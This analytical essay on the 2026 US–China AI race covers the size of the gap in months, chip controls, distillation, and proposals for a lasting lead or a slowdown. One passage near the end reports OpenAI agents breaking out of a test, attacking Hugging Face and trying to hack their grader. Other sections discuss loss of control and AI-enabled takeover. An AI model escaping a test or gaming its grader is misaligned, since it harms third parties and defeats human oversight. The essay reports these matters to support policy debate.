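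The two governments also discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). But on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

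Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took the talks to Shenzhen in November, where Trump and Xi met for the third time that year. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. None of these measures limits how far ahead either country may get. Bessent also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

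### How far ahead the United States is

The strongest evidence that the American lead had vanished came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

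Most people who measure the gap in months find a larger one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, use similar statistics. Because models have taken different tests, both use all the results together to estimate how able each model is and how hard each question is. The gap is the time since the best American model was as able as the best Chinese one is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a commentator who writes as scaling01 (2026) applied Epoch's method to Kimi K3 and compared the result with that of another popular index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a related figure from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for how far open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones.

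| Who measured | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, on Epoch's index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, on tests CAISI chose | about 8 |
| CAISI | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 in July 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
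| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index, using early scores | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| UK AISI, as reported by The Decoder | Best open models against best closed ones | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had built and never published, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Companies can train towards public tests, even unintentionally, but not towards one they have never seen. CAISI's results call for some caution because it works for a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. On its overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5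 had about fourteen times DeepSeek's odds.

An index also depends on how its makers weight the tests. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Chinese companies are good at both. The gap is much wider in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps and the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in browser software, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

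Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). That figure can mislead, because a small difference between scores near the top of a scale can represent many months of work.

"The gap" can also refer to two different lengths of time. The figures in the table all measure how long ago an American model was as good as a Chinese one is today. A government deciding whether it can safely slow down needs to know how long China will take to match the best American model that exists now. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally, scaling01 estimated about 11 months. This forward gap is harder to estimate because it depends on guesses about future Chinese progress. American companies also keep their best models to themselves for a while. Anthropic's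 staff were using a version of Mythos Preview in February, and OpenAI and Anthropic released their next models only in September, after all these measurements.

Based on the better measures together, the American lead in general AI ability was probably about half a year in the summer of 2026, smaller in everyday coding and larger in cyberattack. The lead has not grown steadily since 2022, though one might expect it to have done so if the controls were widening it each year.

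### How the gap stays small

80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. It reports that researchers would expect that advantage to produce an American lead of about 13 months, but it puts the actual lead at six and a half.

AI companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, so a country with less compute can match the leader's models after a delay. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of *k* each year, a country with one sixteenth of the leader's compute is ln(16) / ln(*k*) years behind. A gap of 13 months implies that *k* is about 13. Nobody knows *k* well. One reader of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, thought it reasonable that the compute needed to reach a given test score fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thought the underlying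 methods improved more slowly. The same reader thought a factor of 3 a year was too low. With *k* at 3 the expected gap is 30 months, and with *k* at 60 it is 8.

The formula also suggests that extra chips change the result little. With *k* at 13, doubling the American advantage from 16 to 32 times would add only about three months.

#### Buying, smuggling and renting chips

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but uses only 16 times as much, because China gets so many American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

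Some of the trade is legal. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, because these fall just under the export limits. Other chips are smuggled, and one network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

Renting is the largest channel. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using the same chips in foreign data centres. Tencent rents from the American firm Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They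 planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Renting arguably gives Washington more control than selling does, because it can end a rental at any time but cannot take back a chip that has been sold. Ending a rental would not, however, recover a model that had already been trained.

If all of these channels closed and the American advantage rose to 50 times, the formula gives an expected gap of about 18 months instead of 13. Enforcement has worked in some places. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

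#### Learning from American models

In distillation, a company puts millions of questions to a stronger AI model, records the answers and the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months. The 1992 draft included no plan for a rival that copied American technology. An AI model is easier to copy than a fighter aircraft because its owner sells access to it.

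The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. These two figures are consistent, because quadrupling China's compute would cut its disadvantage from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4. The formula then gives a gap of six and a half months instead of 13.

But if distillation contributed that much, it would explain the entire remaining difference and leave nothing for Chinese engineers to have contributed. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that distillation was serious and worth preventing but did not fully explain China's progress. He argued that it can improve a model only so far and that Chinese companies had published real innovations. If he is right, either the 13-month figure is too high or distillation accounts for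 less than half.

#### Open models

Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so Chinese companies with little compute can build on each other's work and share some of the cost of keeping up. American companies release open models less often, though OpenAI released one in August 2025. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chip controls cannot stop a download, so a company that cannot buy American models, or does not want to pay for them, can use an open one instead. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg analysis that found American systems were still better but Chinese ones were winning customers abroad on price.

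### China's replies

Chinese officials complained at once, and in December 2022 China brought a case against the controls at the World Trade Organization. In a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN on Sullivan's speech, Lamb (2022) attributed American strategy to a Cold War mentality and called it a "recipe for global disorder".

China responded by restricting exports of materials in which it had a near-monopoly. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In April 2025 it did the same for several rare earths used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons, and American carmakers soon ran short. In October it extended the system to foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, copying almost exactly the American claim to control foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China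 suspended the October rules for a year. The Pentagon planners of 1992 had considered denying technology to others, but the published drafts contain nothing about a competitor that could deny the United States something in return.

China has also spent heavily on its own chip industry, including a 2024 state fund of about $47 billion for chip companies, with mixed results. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 percent of the AI chips it made in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower parts for the rest.

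When the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies wanted American chips enough to pay smugglers for them and rent them abroad, but their government cared more about ending its dependence on them. Washington had just banned the H20 and permitted it again within three months, so Beijing could not rely on American supply when planning its industry.

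### For and against the controls

The case for the controls rests on compute. China has far less of it than the United States, and the shortage clearly affects Chinese companies, some of which have sent engineers abroad with suitcases of hard drives because they could not buy the chips they needed at home. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American companies are also short of chips, so a chip that China does not get usually goes to an American customer. A few extra months of lead could be valuable if a dangerous capability first appears during them, because defenders would have time to fix weak software before others could attack it.

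But some of the difference would exist without any controls. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and would have bought fewer chips even in a free market. No one has convincingly separated the effect of the controls from the effect of lower revenue. DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had been free to sell, so its success does not settle the matter either, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

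Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the best-known argument against the controls. He has said that China is only "nanoseconds" behind, that Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of the controls, and that Chinese developers should keep using American technology. 80,000 Hours points out that this argument suits his business well, but it could still be right. If the controls give Huawei a protected market in which to improve, the United States may gain a few months now but in ten years face a stronger supplier that also sells to the rest of the world.

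David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that with an American lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", and he also pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. These positions are compatible if the race is for customers worldwide, but they conflict if the aim is to have better models than China, because Chinese companies are short of chips.

The controls seem able to slow China by some months at most, and only as long as officials keep closing gaps in the rules. They are even less able to prevent the rise of a technological equal than the trade policies of the 1990s were to prevent the rise of an economic one.

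### Denial without reassurance

The February 1992 draft combined offers of security and prosperity with superior strength, but the chip controls keep only the pursuit of superiority. Sullivan described China as "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and willing to spend almost without limit, which implies that he had given up on dissuading it and aimed only to make the attempt harder.

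Neither his speech nor the Action Plan mentions anything that China would gain by accepting second place. "As large of a lead as possible" has no upper limit, so no Chinese concession could satisfy it. This gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, the kind of reaction Steinbruner warned of in 1992. The 1992 draft directed its offers at countries that might become rivals, but similar offers now go to allies, who can buy American chips and models.

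Sullivan later told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition" so that it did not turn into conflict. In November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This approach offered China some reassurance about the danger of war, but China's complaint about the chip controls was that they were meant to hold back its economy.

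Trump's approach is more mixed, since he offers to sell China some of what Biden withheld. But he presented the H200 sales as a business deal, and he reversed his H20 policy so quickly in 2025 that Beijing had little reason to rely on the next permission. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go further than the agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from either side.

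## Proposals for a lasting AI lead, and the objections to them

Sullivan asked in 2022 for "as large of a lead as possible" in chips, but he did not describe how the competition with China might end. Several people in the AI industry have tried to, and they think a lead in AI, unlike the American lead of 1992, could become permanent. Their critics doubt this, or fear what would happen if someone tried to make a lead permanent.

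### An entente of democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and for poor countries, but one section proposes a strategy for democracies that he called an "entente". The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, also used the term. *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2024), quotes the plan at length before attacking it.

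A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called "the stick", and offer a share in the benefits of AI, "the carrot", to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the US programme that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they preferred to "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits.

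Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had recently argued that liberal democracy had no serious ideological rival left. Amodei hoped democracies would keep the upper hand they briefly had then.

The February 1992 draft of the Defense Planning Guidance aimed to convince possible competitors that they had no need to seek a larger role and no hope of succeeding if they tried. Amodei also wants to dissuade rivals from competing by combining an attractive offer with strength they cannot match. In both plans the leader sets the terms. Washington would have protected only interests it considered "legitimate", and the entente would share its benefits in exchange for support.

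But the 1992 Defense Planning Guidance mostly made offers to friends. Germany and Japan were already democracies under American protection, and they gave up little by accepting. Amodei's offer must eventually appeal to the Chinese Communist Party, which would get better medicine and faster growth from a coalition that exists partly to promote democracy. The party could reasonably see that offer as a threat to its rule. The Decoder reported that Amodei also argued, in a January 2026 essay, for using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader who read that would not expect to be left alone after conceding the lead.

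Amodei restated the plan in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that coalition members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another with AI. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned with the coalition could join later if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. Members would gain more from this than the allies did in 1992, because the February draft treated the allies' independent strength as a problem. Members would also depend heavily on the United States, because American companies design most of the chips.

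Amodei wrote in 2024 that the coalition's advantage might be "just a temporary one", but that the coalition could perhaps make it last. The argument depends on how a coalition would do so.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued four months earlier in a long essay called *Situational Awareness* that AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself very quickly, so that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He thought a country with machines far cleverer than people could hack its enemies' systems, build billions of drones, and shoot down nuclear missiles, and that this advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". He therefore wanted the government to take charge of the most advanced work and protect it from spies, because a rival could erase the lead overnight by stealing a finished model.

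Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal rather than conquering it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his plan, in which Washington would make the offer once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner wanted the offer to come in time to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the American effort.

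Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to interfere is much closer to the 1992 draft's offer of security than anything in Amodei's plan is. But the promise would come from a country that could break it without penalty, and China would know this. The offer works best if China trusts the United States, and a race to overwhelming superiority is a poor way to build that trust. Aschenbrenner also did not think victory was certain, and expected China to put up a very serious fight if its government mobilised.

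### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, restricted China's use of foreign data centres, and blocked distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. In the other, Washington has done little or has loosened the rules, and Chinese companies are only a few months behind. They sell cheaper models around the world, and China's military hackers use AI nearly as good as America's.

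Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese companies, and it would profit from rules that keep those companies short of chips and stop them learning from Claude. Its argument may still be right, but the two scenarios leave out some obvious possibilities. Tighter controls might speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, or China might respond by cutting off rare earths, as it did in 2025. Anthropic does address the first possibility and says there is little evidence for it, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

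The formula in the previous section gives a rough check on the 12-to-24-month range. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the American advantage in compute would be about 11 times if Washington tightens access to chips. With that advantage, a 12-month lead requires *k*, the factor by which the compute needed to match a given model falls each year, to be 11, and a 24-month lead requires it to be about 3.3. The estimates in the previous section suggest that *k* is 13 or more, which gives a lead of 11 months at most. A lead of about 12 months is therefore plausible if almost nothing leaks, but 24 months would require more than an advantage in chips.

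Anthropic adds an argument about the use of AI in AI research. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. As AI models do more of this research, the company with the most chips can also run the most AI researchers. In Anthropic's view, a compute advantage "compounds" into better methods and then into a lasting lead.

### When a lead grows and when it stays the same

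Suppose two countries each double the ability of their best AI every four months, and one is four months ahead. If neither changes its pace, the lead will stay at four months, and the leader's AI will always be twice as capable as the follower's.

If AI does the research, a more capable AI also improves faster. A simple equation for this is d*A*/d*t* = *A*², where *A* is ability and *t* is time in years. An AI that starts at *A*₀ then reaches *A*₀ / (1 − *A*₀*t*). After 0.8 years, a leader that starts at 1.2 reaches 30 and a follower that starts at 1.0 reaches 5, so a 20 percent lead has become a sixfold one.

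The follower is still moving along the leader's path, though, so its delay stays at 1/1.0 − 1/1.2 of a year, or two months, as long as both sides follow the same equation. It reaches 30, for example, two months after the leader does. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that under such growth any gap in ability "could only grow over time", which is true of ability but not of the delay.

The follower can also copy the leader by querying its models, hiring its staff or stealing its methods. If copying closes the remaining gap at a rate of a tenth per month, the follower reaches about 12 instead of 5 after 0.8 years.

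| How AI improves | Ability at the start, leader and follower | Ability after 0.8 years | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every four months | 2 and 1 | 10.6 and 5.3 | 4 months throughout |
| d*A*/d*t* = *A*² | 1.2 and 1.0 | 30 and 5 | 2 months throughout |
| The same, with copying | 1.2 and 1.0 | 30 and 12 | falls from 2 months to about two and a half weeks |

In the last case, the leader is still more than twice as capable at the end, so copying slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it. With steady doubling, the same rate of copying would eventually close the gap.

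The equation can't hold for long, because it makes the leader's ability infinite after ten months. Shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would slow growth before then, and how much they would slow it is probably the most important unknown in the debate. AI researchers are of little use without chips to test their ideas, and Anthropic itself says that finding better methods takes a great deal of compute. If compute is the main constraint, growth may stay close to steady doubling, and the first row of the table applies. But a leader with ten times as many chips as its rival would follow a steeper curve, so its lead could grow in months as well as in ability.

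Some evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. Two months later he wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might be able to in the near future. His company was about to sell shares, so he had a reason to describe its technology as powerful, but a warning about losing control of it seems unlikely to attract investors.

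### Turning months into a decisive advantage

A two-month lead can become permanent if the leader uses it to stop everyone else. A *decisive strategic advantage* is superiority great enough for its holder to dominate all others if it chose. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first country to build superintelligence would gain this advantage.

By their account, the doctrine has three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, which gives the leader a rapidly growing advantage. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to make retaliation useless. Finally, it stops all other AI programmes by using these weapons or threatening to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker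 at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

The final step would make the lead permanent. The 1992 drafters hoped to discourage rivals from competing, but under the dominance doctrine the leader forbids competition and can enforce the ban. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hope a good enough offer would make force unnecessary, but in each plan the offer is persuasive because superior force backs it.

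### Would the lead last long enough?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries which abandon safety rules to move faster give up lasting protection for a lead that disappears within months. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

Percentages like these understate the gap in time. Anthropic would also reply that the lead disappears because Washington lets it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. But export rules cannot stop many of the ways they follow. Besides distillation, ChinaTalk lists published research, stolen secrets and gossip at San Francisco house parties. Abiri's conclusion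 holds up well for an American lead of about a year, but it would fail if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few months decided everything.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all mental work as well as people) might not be able to dominate the losers. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would suddenly stop mattering.

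Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligent AI would run the factories too, and that robots could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That could eventually happen, but factories take time to build even with brilliant designers. Aschenbrenner himself thought older militaries would become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". Amodei compares a nation with a three-year lead in AI to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Both scenarios require a lead of years, but the American lead in the summer of 2026 was about half a year.

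A nuclear-armed rival can deter a stronger military with just enough warheads to survive a first strike and get through its defenses. The attacker must be almost certain that no warheads will get through, and no one can fully rehearse such an attack. A president who was 95 percent sure of success would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of losing several cities. An AI lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to give a decisive advantage, though a cyberattack on an enemy's command systems might require less manufacturing than drones or interceptors.

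### War, sabotage and loss of control

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make winning a race to superintelligence so valuable also make the race extremely dangerous. They accept that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But a government that expects its rival to soon gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first. A race also leaves each side less time to make its AI safe, and the winner's government would acquire enough power to threaten democracy at home.

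This argument assumes that decisive advantages are possible, so sceptics about them can't use it. It would also hold if the advantage weren't real, because Chinese leaders who wrongly believed in it might still attack.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that seems close to success. Rival governments could start by spying, then secretly damage the software or chips used for training, and if that failed, attack the data centres or the power plants that supply them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it could keep any one country from racing ahead. They agree that the prize is large, and compare a nation that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors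 facing the Aztecs.

Their argument supports Katzke and Futerman on the danger of attack, but they see the threat of attack as a source of stability. The threat works only if a rival notices in time that a project is close to success, which is much harder than noticing a new missile base. If the leader's ability grew as in the second row of the table, the difference would look small for most of the year and become enormous in the last two months. Better security, meant to protect the lead, would also hide more from rivals. China could respond by attacking early on weak evidence. This does not make a war likely, but a government that plans to win by a wide margin should expect its rival to try to interfere before it wins.

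Tegmark objects that both sides lose if either wins. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because, in his view, AI developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. An American victory would then hand power to machines that neither government controls. He would let companies build "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with particular goals, as long as they met national safety standards. He would hold back AGI until its developers could show that it was safe, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. He expects each country to adopt such rules for its own protection and to cooperate later.

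Anthropic answers that a wide lead makes safety easier. If Chinese models are close behind, American companies will rush their releases and governments will be reluctant to slow them with rules. A company or country that is well ahead has time to stop and check. This is a fair reply to the fear of a close race, but it does not explain how to get a wide lead without racing, and the entente's second step was to "scale quickly".

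Whether rivals could agree to stop depends partly on how they see the prize. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against AI risks. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how uncertain both sides are that the prize exists. In one outcome, called Trust, each side prefers to pause but fears the other would not. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, Subversion ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe. Cutting its supply of chips does not have this effect.

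If this is right, it counts against relying on chip controls alone. But a model with two players and four quantities leaves out much, including copying. A laggard that learns mostly from the leader cannot get very far once the leader stops. The model's lesson about the prize may be more robust. Trump likes to say that "whoever wins AI wins", and governments that believe this have little reason to accept second place.

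### Who would hold the power

The entente's supporters assume that democracies would use overwhelming power better than China would. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, finds this division into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic. It points out that Amodei would be giving the technology to the American military, whose commander in chief had just invaded a foreign country. The objection also applies to the 1992 strategy, since forces that no one could oppose made the invasion of Iraq possible.

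Amodei takes the danger more seriously than this criticism suggests. In his June essay he wrote that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". A government with an automated army would not need soldiers willing to obey an unlawful order, and an AI could work out the most private details of a citizen's life from data that companies already sell. He proposed to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, to put such weapons under the oversight of courts as well as commanders, to stop the government buying bulk data on Americans, and to give anyone facing legal action by the government the right to use AI as capable as the government's own. His January essay rejected domestic mass surveillance and propaganda outright.

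These proposals are sensible, but nearly all of them protect Americans from their own government and give foreign countries little protection. Other coalition members could object to American behaviour, but they would rely on American chips and defence, much as the allies of 1992 relied on American troops, and coalitions that depend this heavily on one member rarely restrain it.

Companies raise a similar problem. Dave Karpf, an American political communication scholar and longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei has answered part of this criticism by calling for laws that would bind Anthropic too, and by pointing to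 the independent trust that helps govern the company.

### A lead as time for safety

For years Amodei argued that careful companies should stay at the front. Then, in September 2026, he began to describe the lead as something to use up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

His first reason was that AI now helped to build better AI, and the process could outrun people's ability to understand it. His second was an incident that July, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying, among other things, to hack the program that graded them. Little harm resulted, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of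 the internet.

Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone seriously, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous ones. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

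His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may improve, with government help where competition law forbids such agreements. Democracies would then try to coordinate with governments such as China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

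Amodei kept the entente's strategy towards China. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and action against distillation. The size of the American lead therefore limits how much time democracies can spend on safety on their own. In the second row of the table, the follower would draw level if the leader stopped for two months.

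The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. That reading leaves out the danger that worried Amodei, but he did ask China to accept both a slower race and a permanent disadvantage.

#### How much a slowdown would cost

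The lead may shrink less than the table suggests, because the follower's progress depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back new models for six months longer. If Chinese companies gain about six months from following the Americans, the delay would leave them with six months' less new material to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. Restricting the compute that American companies use for training would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. With *k* at 13, halving that compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

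Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. He argues that having about nine times China's AI compute matters more to the US than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers, so it could regain speed after a pause. He considers the risks that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, and that the export controls might fail during the slowdown. The second risk seems more serious because Trump was already licensing some chip sales to China.

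Amodei suggested the arms control agreements of the 1970s as a model for a limit on AI that improves itself, but such a limit would be harder to verify. The New Indian Express objects that those agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China would have to admit evaluators too.

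#### The six-week delay

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wanted to go slowly through what he called the most treacherous stretch of the journey.

Anthropic had also delayed its own work, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted better protection against theft and better control of the model's behaviour, and would wait longer if the January results were not good enough.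 It would also try out a rule that, for 14 days after training, any new model that advances the state of the art could not be used to improve the next generation. Research on safety and security could continue during that time.

Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. This would directly limit AI's improvement of itself, because only about four to six generations of models could follow one another in a year, even if building each took no time. Growth could still accelerate if each generation improved by more than the last, but not just because the cycles became shorter. A rival that did not wait would not face this limit.

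Critics question how much Anthropic has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. In October, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale mentioned the delay as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus would be legally dangerous, and so believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The sale raised $81.3 billion and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

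Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that its good safety practices spread to other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that competitors must also speed up to keep pace with Anthropic. Amodei concedes that leading also accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in first place.

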